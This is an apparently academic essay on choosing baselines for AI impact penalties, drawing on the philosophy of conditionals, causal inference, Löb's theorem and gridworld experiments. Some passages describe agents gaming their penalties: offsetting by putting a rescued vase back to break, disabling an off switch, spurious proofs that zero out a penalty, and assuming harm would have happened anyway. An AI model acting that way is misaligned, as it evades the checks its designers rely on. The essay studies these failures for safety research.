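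Hájek also doubts that Edgington's numbers are probabilities, partly because probabilities are supposed to guide betting. If nobody tossed a fair die at noon, Edgington would give 5/6 to "it would have landed above one". But a bet on the die landing above one if tossed is called off when nobody tosses it, so nobody should then pay anything for it. One could reply that the number guides the bets of an imagined earlier self. Hájek isn't convinced but doesn't regard the matter as settled. An impact penalty can use the number either way, because the number affects the agent's score whether or not anyone could bet on it.

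Some subjunctives also hold the outcome fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the FBI had narrowed the suspects to Oswald and Jones. Asked why she brought Jones in, the director could reasonably say, "If Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones." An inspector who had narrowed the suspects to the robot and the cat could likewise say that if it hadn't been the robot, it would have been the cat. A baseline based on this sentence would include the same outcome, so the robot would not be penalized for it, despite the "would have".

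### A robot that puts out fires

Earlier probabilities can also mislead when nothing surprising has happened. Imagine a building where there is a fire on one day in ten. A robot sprays water on 90% of the days with a fire and on 5% of the other days. A fire burns the building down unless the robot sprays. On average, 1,000 such days look like this:

| | Robot sprays | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
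| Fire | 90 | 10 |
| No fire | 45 | 855 |

Suppose the robot has sprayed today and the building is standing. There are three ways to work out how likely the building is to burn in the baseline:

- **Condition on inaction.** The robot did nothing on 865 days, and the building burned on 10 of them, so *P*(burns | no spray) is about 1.2%.
- **Intervene.** If someone had kept the robot still on all 1,000 days, the building would have burned on 100 of them, so *P*(burns | *do*(no spray)) is 10%.
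- **Intervene, but keep what today's spraying tells us.** The robot sprayed on 135 days, and there was a fire on 90 of them, so the chance that the building would have burned today is about 67%.

The 1.2% is low because the robot is usually idle when there is no fire. It correctly describes the days when the robot did nothing, but today wasn't one of them. The 10% is the average over both kinds of day:

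$$0.135 \times 0.667 + 0.865 \times 0.0116 \approx 0.1$$

The penalty depends on the deviation measure as well as the baseline. One measure could be 1 if the building is standing in one state and burned down in the other, and 0 otherwise. Another could be any shortfall in the building's value from its expected value in the baseline, where the building is worth 1 if dry, 0.8 if the robot has soaked it and 0 if it has burned down.

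| Baseline | Building burns | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on inaction | 1.2% | 0.012β | 0.19β |
| Intervene | 10% | 0.1β | 0.1β |
| Intervene, given that the robot sprayed | 67% | 0.67β | 0 |

If the penalty counts any change, it penalises the robot for saving the building, so the indicative baseline is the most lenient. If the penalty counts lost value, the indicative baseline is the strictest, because on that baseline the water damage achieved almost nothing. Edgington observes a similar pattern in the Kennedy sentences. We accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but not "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." We can also accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, no one else would have" but not "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, no one else did." So the subjunctive isn't just a stronger version of the indicative.

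The choice of baseline can change what the robot does. Let β be 1, and suppose the robot earns 0.15 each time it sprays. With the intervention baseline and the lost-value measure, spraying scores 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, so the robot sprays. With the indicative baseline, spraying scores about −0.04, so the robot does nothing. But if the robot stopped spraying, its idle days would include every fire, *P*(burns | no spray) would rise to 10%, and spraying would be worthwhile again. The indicative baseline depends on the robot's own behavior, while the intervention baseline stays at 10%. If the robot became more reliable and sprayed 99% of fires, the indicative probability would fall to about 0.12%, so inaction would seem safer as the robot got better at its job.

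Adams's and Skyrms's accounts also give different probabilities in this example. Adams's earlier conditional probability is 1.2%, even if we take it from the morning, before anything has happened. Skyrms's sum treats a world with a fire and a world without one separately. It gives 10% using our beliefs from that morning and 67% once we know that the robot has sprayed.

The zero in the table leaves out some damage. On a third of the days when the robot sprays, there is no fire and the water only does harm. Richens and colleagues would count this as an expected harm of 1/3 × 0.2, or about 0.07, separate from the expected benefit of 2/3 × 0.8, or about 0.53. They prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected value between an action and the default, which here is 0.8 − 0.33. A penalty on harm alone would still give the robot a reason to avoid false alarms.

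Evidential and causal decision theory differ in the same way as the two baselines. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* explains the dispute with Newcomb's problem. You can take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory uses *P(outcome | action)*, so taking only the opaque box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. Causal decision theory evaluates each action by what it would cause. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always gives you $1,000 more. An indicative baseline treats inaction as evidence, as evidential decision theory treats actions, while a baseline built on *do(N)* uses what inaction would cause. Kment recommends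 the evidential method on the assumption that facts beyond your influence determine your choice, the causal method on the assumption that they don't, and a weighted average if you are unsure. A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute to choose a baseline, since an agent can choose its actions by one method while the penalty uses the other.

### When the two baselines agree

A random switch makes conditioning and intervening agree, as long as we condition on the switch and not just on the robot being idle. Suppose the switch disables the fire robot on 1% of days. The building burns on 10% of those days, the same rate as if we had intervened to disable the robot. But the robot is also idle on most other days for its usual reasons, so the building still burns on only about 1.3% of all the robot's idle days.

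Another way to make them agree is to include the agent's reasons in the model. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, state the condition as a lemma. If *X* includes all the direct causes of an action *A*, then

$$P(Y \mid X, do(A)) = P(Y \mid X, A)$$

Suppose the robot sprays exactly when an alarm sounds, so the alarm is the only direct cause of spraying. The alarm sounds in 90% of fires and on 5% of other days. If someone kept the robot still, the building would burn with probability 67% on a day when the alarm sounds and 1.2% on a day when it doesn't. The indicative baseline should give the same probabilities once we condition on the alarm.

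The robot stays idle on quiet days but never when the alarm sounds, so *P*(burns | no spray, alarm) is zero divided by zero. The lemma requires inaction to have a positive probability in each situation the model distinguishes, not just overall. Adding the device that disables the robot on 1% of days gives this probability a value. Over 1,000 days, the robot is then idle during an alarm on about 1.35 days, and the building burns on 0.9 of those 1.35 days, or 67%.

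Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own experience normally meets the condition about causes, because it is aware of what makes it act. They give the example of an athlete whose injury affects both whether she shoots and whether the shot goes in. The athlete knows about the injury and can allow for it, but a coach who doesn't know will misjudge how much shooting helps. The argument also covers an agent that learns from others when everyone sees the whole situation, as in the board game Go. The argument is less reassuring if a separate program calculates the penalty, because a program that detects the robot's movements but not its alarm is in the same position as the coach.

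The lemma also doesn't let us use evidence about how things turned out, which further limits the agreement. If inspectors find a scorched wall after the robot has sprayed, they know there was a fire, and the chance that the building would have burned rises from 67% to 100%. Schulte and Poupart call questions that use such evidence hindsight questions, and they show that conditional probabilities can't answer them even when an agent learns from its own experience. To answer them, a designer needs a causal model of the kind Pearl's three steps use.

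Leitgeb expects indicative and subjunctive supposition to give similar results when a person has no relevant evidence about the antecedent or consequent and doesn't know the causal structure. Both conditions often hold when the antecedent is about the future, which would explain why "if I do nothing" and "if I were to do nothing" usually sound interchangeable to someone planning ahead.

### Learning the baseline from logs

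A designer without a model of the environment may have to learn one from records of what an agent did. Suppose the designer trains a model to predict whether the building burns, using only whether the robot sprayed. With the records above, a perfectly trained model predicts a 1.2% chance of burning for inaction. More records of the same kind would only narrow the estimate around 1.2%.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that the same problem arises in models that predict many steps ahead. A model given only the starting state and the sequence of actions learns the observed conditional probability, which generally differs from the probability under an intervention, because the agent may have chosen its later actions in response to things missing from the model's input. A model that is also given the observations along the way correctly predicts the result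 of an intervention.

The records often come from a different agent with better information. Schulte and Poupart describe a self-driving car that learns from human drivers, who brake when the tail light of the car in front comes on, but the learner doesn't see the light. To the learner, braking and not braking seem to happen in similar situations, although the drivers only kept going when the road ahead was clear. If "keep going" were the null action, a baseline learned from these records would make that action look much safer than it is.

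Recording every reason for the agent's actions removes this bias but leaves fewer examples of inaction in each situation. If the fire robot fails to spray on one alarm day in a hundred, a designer needs about 74,000 days of records to see 100 such failures. If the robot never fails, the records contain no examples. A neural network will still produce a prediction for what happens when the alarm sounds and the robot stays idle, but it has to extrapolate from other situations.

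The difficulty is explicit in Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, who train models to predict only what an action changes. They derive a formula for learning this from ordinary records. It compares the probability that the agent took action *a*, given the event *z* that followed, with the probability of *a* beforehand:

$$h(z) = \frac{P(a \mid s, z)}{\rho(a \mid s)} - 1$$

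A positive *h* means that *a* makes *z* more likely than it would be on average over the available actions. Here ρ is the probability of choosing each action in state *s*, and the method requires every action to have a nonzero probability. If the null action has a probability of 0.01, the formula multiplies any error in the numerator by 100. If its probability is zero, the formula is undefined, as is an indicative baseline.

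Chen and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by copying a simulated state and running each action from its own copy. The copies differ only in the initial action, since they all get the same random disturbances and the same later actions. They do this for four simulated bodies, including a cart balancing a pole and a walking figure, and follow each copy for 12 steps. One of the initial actions is to apply no force. The experimenters impose this action, so the agent doesn't need to have chosen it before. This amounts to carrying out *do(N)*, but it requires a simulator or a resettable environment, which a designer with only a log doesn't have.

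A definition can at least make clear which quantity the designer is trying to estimate. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* says that an action has a side effect if intervening to perform it gives different probabilities for some external record or system than the null action does, and the agent can't freely and immediately undo the change. Someone who estimated these probabilities from days when the agent happened to be idle would have the wrong quantity, even if the estimate were precise.

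### When the AI fails to start

Armstrong and Levinstein's proposed random switch makes the two baselines agree only if everyone is sure how it works. A small calculation shows why people who see the AI fail to start should doubt their probability estimates.

Suppose the gas is meant to block the signal one time in a billion. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the apparatus is faulty, in which case it blocks the signal half the time. If the AI doesn't start, the probability of a fault is

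$$\frac{0.000001 \times 0.5}{0.000001 \times 0.5 + 0.000000001} \approx 0.998$$

The operators should be almost certain that something is wrong. If the gas were meant to block the signal one time in fifty, the same failure would leave the probability of a fault at about one in 40,000. The switch's failure rate therefore matters once anyone doubts the switch, because a very low rate keeps the AI available but also makes inaction strong evidence of a fault.

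The two baselines now differ. An AI that conditions on not starting compares the actual world with one where the apparatus is almost certainly faulty. If the fault also tends to damage the building's power supply, the baseline includes that damage, and the penalty counts a working power supply as part of the AI's impact. An AI that intervenes on the signal keeps the probability of a fault at one in a million, so its baseline has a working power supply.

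In both baselines, the operators see only that the AI is off, so they call an engineer. The engineer usually finds a fault in the indicative baseline and usually finds none in the subjunctive one.

The operators may then restart the AI. If the restart works, the baseline contains the same AI running an hour late, and most of what it does will happen there too. The penalty would cover little more than the delay, much as it would if a second agent took over the task. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using separate methods, which Armstrong had proposed elsewhere, to handle the operators' doubts and restart attempts.

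They also recommend sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is active. This keeps the AI's mere presence from making a difference, whereas a box is usually meant to stop an AI from affecting the world. Operators who can't tell that the AI has failed to start have no reason to call an engineer. They might still become suspicious if they were waiting for an answer, but the backup system would send them a random message when the AI is off.

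## Does the vacuity return when an agent can deduce its own action?

A subjunctive baseline avoided vacuity because the robot could have stood still, even though it moved. It is less clear that a deterministic program could have acted differently, since it always gives the same output for the same inputs. A robot that knows its own code and inputs may be able to prove that it will take the straight path. The antecedent "if my program had output the null action" is then as impossible as a sum having a different answer. Philosophers call a subjunctive conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible.

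The impossibility applies only to the program's output. The robot would have stood still if a wire had come loose or if its designers had installed different code, so "if the robot had stood still" is an ordinary counterfactual. The robot's certainty that it will move doesn't turn this counterfactual into a counterpossible. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example "If thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished." Anyone who considers this sentence knows that thinking has occurred, but the universe could have stayed lifeless, so the sentence is false rather than vacuously true.

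### Whether counterpossibles are all true

On the closest-world account, every counterpossible is true, because its antecedent holds in no possible world. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, compares this to saying that all the zebras in an office are wearing pants, which is vacuously true if the office has no zebras. For the robot, this brings back the problem with the material conditional. "If my program had output the null action, the vase would have been whole" is true, but so is the same sentence with "broken" in place of "whole".

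Williamson accepts this result, which he calls orthodoxy, and argues for it roughly as follows:

1. The truth of a counterfactual depends on which possible worlds make its antecedent true and which make its consequent true.
2. The consequent matters only in worlds where the antecedent is true, because the conditional is about what would hold if the antecedent did.
3. If there are no such worlds, changing the consequent makes no difference, so all counterpossibles have the same truth value.
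4. "If *A* had been so, *A* would have been so" is always true, even when *A* is impossible.
5. Therefore all counterpossibles are true.

Many of them seem false, however. Suppose the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible. It seems false that sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared, and true that they would not have. Williamson's explanation is that people use a rule of thumb, treating "if *A*, *B*" and "if *A*, *C*" as incompatible whenever *B* and *C* are incompatible. The rule works only when *A* is possible. Here *A* is impossible, so we correctly accept that the children would not have cared, but wrongly reject the claim that they would have.

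Williamson also argues that vacuously true counterpossibles can be informative. Someone who suspects that Plato and Socrates were the same person might hear from a trusted friend that if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. The listener can then work out that Plato and Socrates were different people. Similarly, a designer could learn from the two sentences about the vase that the program could not have output the null action, but the designer would still have no baseline.

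Philosophers who reject the orthodox view hold that some counterpossibles are false. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example from computer science. P equals NP if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The claim "if P equalled NP, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail" would still seem right after someone proved that P and NP differ, whereas "if P equalled NP, the cryptography would be unaffected" would still seem wrong.

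The usual way to allow for such differences is to add impossible worlds to the closest-world account. The baseline could then be an impossible world where the program outputs the null action, everything else works normally and the vase is whole. But the account then needs a rule for which impossible worlds are close. Some philosophers hold that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. Kocurek discusses Vander Laan's counterexample to this view. A student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The
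 claim "If this program were to print 'Contradiction!', Peano arithmetic would be consistent" seems false. Yet the program could print the message because of a computer fault, and in that possible world arithmetic would still be consistent. When we judge the claim false, we seem to assume that the computer is working properly, even though a world where it works properly and prints the message is impossible.

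The robot's designer faces the same choice between a faulty robot that stands still and a working robot whose program gives an impossible output. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) argues that earlier work gives the impossible too little structure, and proposes a logic that divides it into layers. In such a logic, "the vase would have been broken" can be false, but the designer still has to specify the world that makes it false.

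### The 5-and-10 problem

For an agent that chooses by proving things about itself, vacuous truths can affect the choice. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. Let *A*() be the output of the agent's program and *U*() the amount it receives, which is whatever it takes. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of this form, where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10:

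$$(A() = 5 \supset U() = x) \;\wedge\; (A() = 10 \supset U() = y)$$

The agent takes $5 if it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, and otherwise takes $10. With enough time to search, it always finds such a proof, though one would expect it not to.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

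$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

So the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*" only if it can already prove *P*. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that when *P* is a contradiction, this becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

Now let *P* be "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

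1. Suppose *P* is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, so it takes $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true. It doesn't take $10, so the second half is vacuously true.
4. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable, so the agent finds a proof and takes $5.

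Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the money would pay nothing, but that statement is true only because the agent rejects the money. The proof contains no mistake, so thinking for longer won't help.

The result depends on the agent taking $5 when it finds a proof and $10 by default. An agent that accepted any proof about the two payoffs and tried short proofs first would take $10, because the real payoffs have a very short proof here. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. In a complicated world, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

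The argument does not require an endless search either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It considers a program that cooperates only if it can prove, within a limit *k*, that its opponent will cooperate. For every sufficiently large *k*, two copies of this program find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. *Math for AI safety* also describes an automated system that uses Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to write proofs that pairs of programs cooperate.

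### The same proof in an impact penalty

This could affect an impact penalty. In an invented example, a robot can take either the straight path, which breaks a vase, or the null action, ∅, which leaves it whole. The straight path scores 6 minus any penalty, and doing nothing scores 0. With β = 10, the straight path should score 6 − 10 = −4, so the robot should do nothing.

Suppose the designers define the baseline by what the robot can prove before it moves. The robot takes the straight path if it can prove *P*:

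$$A() = \varnothing \supset \text{the vase ends up broken}$$

*P* is the statement "if I do nothing, the world ends up as my action would leave it". If *P* is true, the baseline matches the result of the straight path, so the penalty appears to be zero. If the robot finds no proof of *P*, it does nothing.

1. Suppose *P* is provable.
2. The robot finds a proof and takes the straight path.
3. "*A*() = ∅" is then false, so *P* is vacuously true.
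4. The robot can therefore prove that if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable. The robot calculates a penalty of zero and breaks the vase.

If the robot's search is too short to find the proof, it stands still and the vase stays whole, so *P* is false for that robot. Giving the robot enough computing power to find the proof makes it break the vase.

The robot can also prove "if I do nothing, the vase ends up whole" directly from how the room works. This doesn't contradict *P*, since both conditionals are true if the robot moves, and it will. In a room this simple, the designers could solve the problem by telling the robot to ignore *P* whenever it finds this other proof. But spurious proofs can also make a penalty too large. Suppose the robot can take a harmless detour, but does nothing if it proves that taking the detour breaks the vase. If that conditional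 is provable, the robot does nothing, which makes the conditional vacuously true. By Löb's theorem, the conditional is therefore provable, so the robot never takes the detour.

Replacing the material conditional with an orthodox subjunctive about the program's output wouldn't help. Once it is settled that the program outputs the straight path, "if my program had output the null action, the vase would have been broken" is a counterpossible, and on Williamson's view all counterpossibles are true. If the robot's logic includes that principle, the same five steps work.

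### Better rules for searching

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a more careful way to choose by proof. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. It goes down the list until it finds an outcome that some action provably leads to, and takes that action.

This rule largely protects the agent from spurious proofs about its own choice. Suppose it could prove that it won't take some action *a*. It could then prove vacuously that *a* leads to the best outcome, so the rule would make it take either *a* or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. Taking *a* would contradict the proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, either the agent really gets the best outcome or there is no action it can prove it won't take.

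The protection doesn't extend to questions about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. If we ask which output would be best for this program, the procedure can prove that the program never outputs Med, and therefore that if the program outputs Med, the result is worth 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med.

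A separate program that calculates the robot's penalty may be in the same position. After the robot has chosen, the program can run the robot's code, prove that the robot didn't output the null action, and then prove that any state at all is the baseline.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has argued more generally that an agent can use material conditionals to compare its options only until it knows what it will do. After that, the conditionals about its other options are all vacuously true. They are also vacuous for an observer with enough computing power to work out the agent's choice in advance. Taylor therefore finds it hard to see how one agent could use such conditionals to judge another's action. In the vase example, an auditor couldn't recalculate the penalty after the robot acts. Recording the baseline in advance wouldn't be enough, because the robot finds the spurious proof before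 it moves.

### Making the action unpredictable

A designer could try to prevent spurious proofs by making the robot's action random. Suppose a switch replaces the program's output with the null action 2% of the time, and *P* now describes what the robot does, not what the program outputs. Even if the program chooses the straight path, the robot may stand still and leave the vase whole, which would make *P* false. The robot can no longer prove that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

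The robot must be unable to predict the switch. If it learns that the switch won't operate today, or if the "random" numbers come from a program it can run, the spurious proof returns. Demski and Garrabrant similarly point out that general uncertainty may not help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still have the same trouble within that 95%.

Relying on accidental faults gives the wrong baseline. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. If the agent assumes it takes that action, it infers that it is damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset. This could make the best action look worse than the alternative. Similarly, if a robot stands still only when damaged, its conditional baseline includes the damage, as with the AI's faulty switch.

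Deliberate randomness gives the agent real experience of inaction, but that experience may be misleading. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, someone applies to be a security guard and the interviewer can read their source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could predict it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled policy of stealing. Similarly, a robot that pauses at random learns how people respond to a working robot that occasionally pauses. People may wait for that robot, but they would find another way to do the job if it were always idle.

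In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) modify AIXI, an idealized agent that considers all computable environments and treats its own actions as coming from outside them. The modified agent uses a single distribution to predict both its actions and what it observes. This distribution gives every action a positive probability without a random switch, so a baseline conditional on the null action is always defined. However, conditioning on an action gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it, much as in evidential decision theory.

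Wyeth and Hutter prove that this agent can fail in an environment that returns each action as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the agent assigns to the correct sequence of rewards falls towards zero. However, an adversary chooses those actions, and they don't know whether the agent would choose them itself. They also prove that a standard way of normalizing the distribution lets the agent learn any deterministic environment. A baseline that relies on a conditional probability may therefore be inaccurate even when that probability is well defined.

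### Conditional expectations and Troll Bridge

Demski has argued that what an agent expects would happen if it took an action should equal what it expects conditional on taking it. If the two differ, someone can offer the agent a set of bets that it will accept but that lose money whatever happens. The fire robot example doesn't clearly refute this, because conditioning and intervening give the same answer if the robot knows whether its alarm has sounded and has some chance of staying idle in either case.

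A harder case for Demski's view is a decision problem that *Troll Bridge* describes, with results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. A troll will blow up the bridge, giving the agent −10, if it crosses for "a dumb reason". To keep conditional probabilities defined, the agent follows a "chicken rule", which makes it take any action to which it gives probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. The agent should usually expect to be safe, but it can reason as follows:

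1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10.
2. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does lead to −10.
4. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing leads to −10, and the agent stays put.

The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001, because it treats the explosion as certain if it crosses. One kind of learning agent might cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop crossing.

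The vase example can have the same structure. Suppose the robot follows the chicken rule and calculates the penalty for the straight path as 10 × *P*(whole | ∅). Suppose also that if the rule makes the robot stand still, a maintenance system detects a fault and cuts the power, which releases a clamp and drops the vase. Let *R* be "if I do nothing, the vase ends up broken". If *R* is provable, the penalty is zero and the straight path scores 6. The robot would then stand still only because of the chicken rule, in which case the vase would break. So *R* is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The robot takes the straight path and expects no penalty, although standing still for an ordinary reason would have left the vase whole.

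The conditional probability is defined here because the robot still assigns a positive probability to standing still. The baseline is false because of what the robot takes inaction to be evidence of, so avoiding division by zero isn't enough to make the baseline correct.

To avoid this, Demski suggests that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in real situations, but that the agent shouldn't calculate the first from the second. The two can then differ inside the proof. Suppose *R* is provable, but the robot still expects that the vase would be whole if it did nothing. The penalty is then 10, so the robot stands still. The vase stays whole, so *R* is false. The robot can no longer show that *R* is true if provable, and the spurious proof fails. Demski hasn't worked out in general where such counterfactual expectations should come from. For an impact penalty, they can come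 from a model of the room.

### Treating the action as an input

Let *f* be a function that takes an action and returns the resulting condition of the vase. The actual result is *f*(*A*()), and the baseline is *f*(∅). The sentence that the robot has to prove becomes

$$f(\varnothing) = \text{broken}$$

This sentence doesn't mention *A*(), so the robot can't make it true by moving. It is false, because *f*(∅) is "whole". The argument from Löb's theorem therefore fails at step 3, and the robot correctly calculates a score of −4 for the straight path. Penalties that run the null action through a transition function work the same way, so a robot's ability to predict itself doesn't make their baselines vacuous.

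Demski and Garrabrant call agents in such models "dualistic" and compare them to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't need to think about themselves as part of it. Real agents are part of their environment. Demski and Garrabrant accept that correct counterfactuals are easy to write down from outside, but say this is because we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, "which is most of the work". The designer of an impact penalty can often make this separation, but it may leave things out.

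Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that could overheat because some actions need more computation than others. Suppose the robot's planning overheats a circuit and starts a fire. If the baseline replaces only the planning's final output, it includes the same planning and fire, so the robot receives no penalty for the fire.

Copies of the agent raise another difficulty. Suppose two robots run the same program in identical rooms, and each breaks a vase. If we replace only one robot's action with the null action, the other robot still breaks its vase, so the baseline has one whole vase and the first robot's penalty is β. If we instead suppose that their shared program had output the null action, neither robot moves, so the baseline has two whole vases and each robot's penalty is 2β. The penalties then total 4β for two broken vases.

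Supposing that the shared program gives a different output is a logical counterfactual, the kind Soares and Fallenstein want agents to use when choosing. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies, each copy can then recognize that both will cooperate or both will defect. One way to formalize this is a graph like Pearl's, with the program's output as a node that affects every copy. But someone then has to identify the copies, including any written in different programming languages. The graph also has to show what happens to programs that only resemble or predict the agent, such as one that matches its choice 80% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein say it isn't clear that a satisfactory general method exists.

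Impact penalties can also require counterfactuals about people. In 2018, Turner discussed agents that try to prevent other people's side effects as well as their own. One of Turner's solutions compares the result of the agent's plan with what would happen if the agent did nothing but the human acted as if the agent had carried out the plan. Turner explicitly assumed that we can reason sensibly about counterfactuals for all agents. In a simulation, the programmer can provide these counterfactuals, but someone has to work out how real people would act.

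### Different code, or the same code with a different output

Functional decision theory, which Soares helped develop, tells an agent to consider what would happen if its decision algorithm gave each possible output. Critics object that this requires a theory of counterpossibles. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, replies that whether it does depends on what "its decision algorithm" means. If it means the specific function the agent uses, a different output is mathematically impossible. If it means whichever algorithm the agent uses, the antecedent is possible, because the agent could have used a different one. Kocurek thinks the second meaning is enough for most people, who don't know their own algorithms. But an artificial agent with access to its source code may be certain which function it uses, and in that case the critics' objection still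 applies.

For the vase, a designer could suppose that the robot had different code, which made it stand still. This is possible, and if nothing else changes, the vase stays whole. In Taylor's similar proposal for decisions, an agent that had acted differently would have had different source code. But then its programmers must also have acted differently. Demski objects that the most plausible worlds with different code may be very unlike ours. A robot whose code keeps it still, for instance, might be a display model in a shop, with no vase nearby. The designer can avoid this by stipulating that only the code changes, but that is an intervention on the code.

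For an agent that is certain of its own code, Kocurek suggests reinterpreting the words of the supposition. We look for an interpretation of "my program outputs the null action" that makes it true, then ask what else is true under that interpretation. This lets us reason about an impossible output without impossible worlds. It also helps with Schwarz's worry that supposing a contradiction could break the laws of probability, for instance by making both a sentence and its negation certain. Kocurek distinguishes the agent's own use of "not" from the theorist's, so the agent may accept a contradiction in its own terms while the theorist's probabilities still obey the usual laws.

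The method doesn't determine a baseline by itself. An interpretation that changes what "my program" refers to can leave the vase whole, but another could also change what "whole" means. Kocurek says context determines which interpretations are reasonable, so the designer would have to specify which ones to use.

Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents could learn which assumptions about counterpossibles give them the most utility in typical situations. This could be risky for an impact penalty. If the robot's utility is its score after the penalty, it would get the most utility by assuming that the vase would have broken anyway.

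## Which faults of inaction baselines remain whichever conditional is used?

An inaction baseline may be poor even if the designer has picked the right conditional and can work out exactly what would have happened had the agent not acted, because "had not acted" can mean several things. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If nobody had switched the agent on, the human would have kept driving and the car would still be on the road. If the agent had taken over and then done nothing, the car would have crashed. If it had driven for an hour and left out only its latest steering command, the car would be an hour further on and starting to leave its lane.

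These baselines still differ from one another whichever kind of conditional is used. A designer who prefers conditional probabilities could put a random switch on the agent's start-up, on its whole series of commands or on a single command. Conditioning on each switch in turn would give the same three answers.

### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds where an agent moves one square at a time. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and updates it from experience. It trained for 10,000 episodes, taking fewer and fewer random actions over the first 9,000 and none in the last 1,000. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that performed best. They measured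 performance with a score the agent never saw, scaled so that 1 meant the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 meant the unsafe behaviour.

In the sushi restaurant, the agent earned 50 for reaching its goal. With relative reachability and the starting state as the baseline, it scored 0 because it took the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The customer also eats the dish in either inaction baseline, so with those the agent left it alone.

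In another task, a belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns 50 for taking the vase off. With the inaction baseline and a discounted form of relative reachability, in which a state counts for less the longer it takes to reach, the agent again scored 0, because it took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing since the start, so a rescued vase counted as a deviation at every remaining step. Undoing one's own effects to return to the baseline in this way is called offsetting.

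| Baseline, with discounted relative reachability | Sushi task | Vase task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish off the belt | Rescues the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Rescues the vase |

None of the eight values of β prevented either failure. The agent earned the same reward of 50 whether or not it misbehaved, and moving did not reduce that reward, so even a small penalty was enough to determine whether it misbehaved.

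Offsetting also depended on the deviation measure. It disappeared when relative reachability ignored delay and counted only losses. The agent could put the vase back on the belt at any time, so taking it off made nothing unreachable and left nothing to offset. But in a task where the agent could disable its own off switch, agents with the inaction baseline disabled it under penalties that counted only losses and left it alone under penalties that counted any change.

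An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi task and 0.98 in the vase task, so these tasks show which penalties create a new bad incentive. A third task tested whether penalties prevent damage. Without a penalty, the agent pushed a box into a corner from which it could not be retrieved. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both prevented this with all three baselines. Nothing in that world changed unless the agent changed it, so the baselines differed little.

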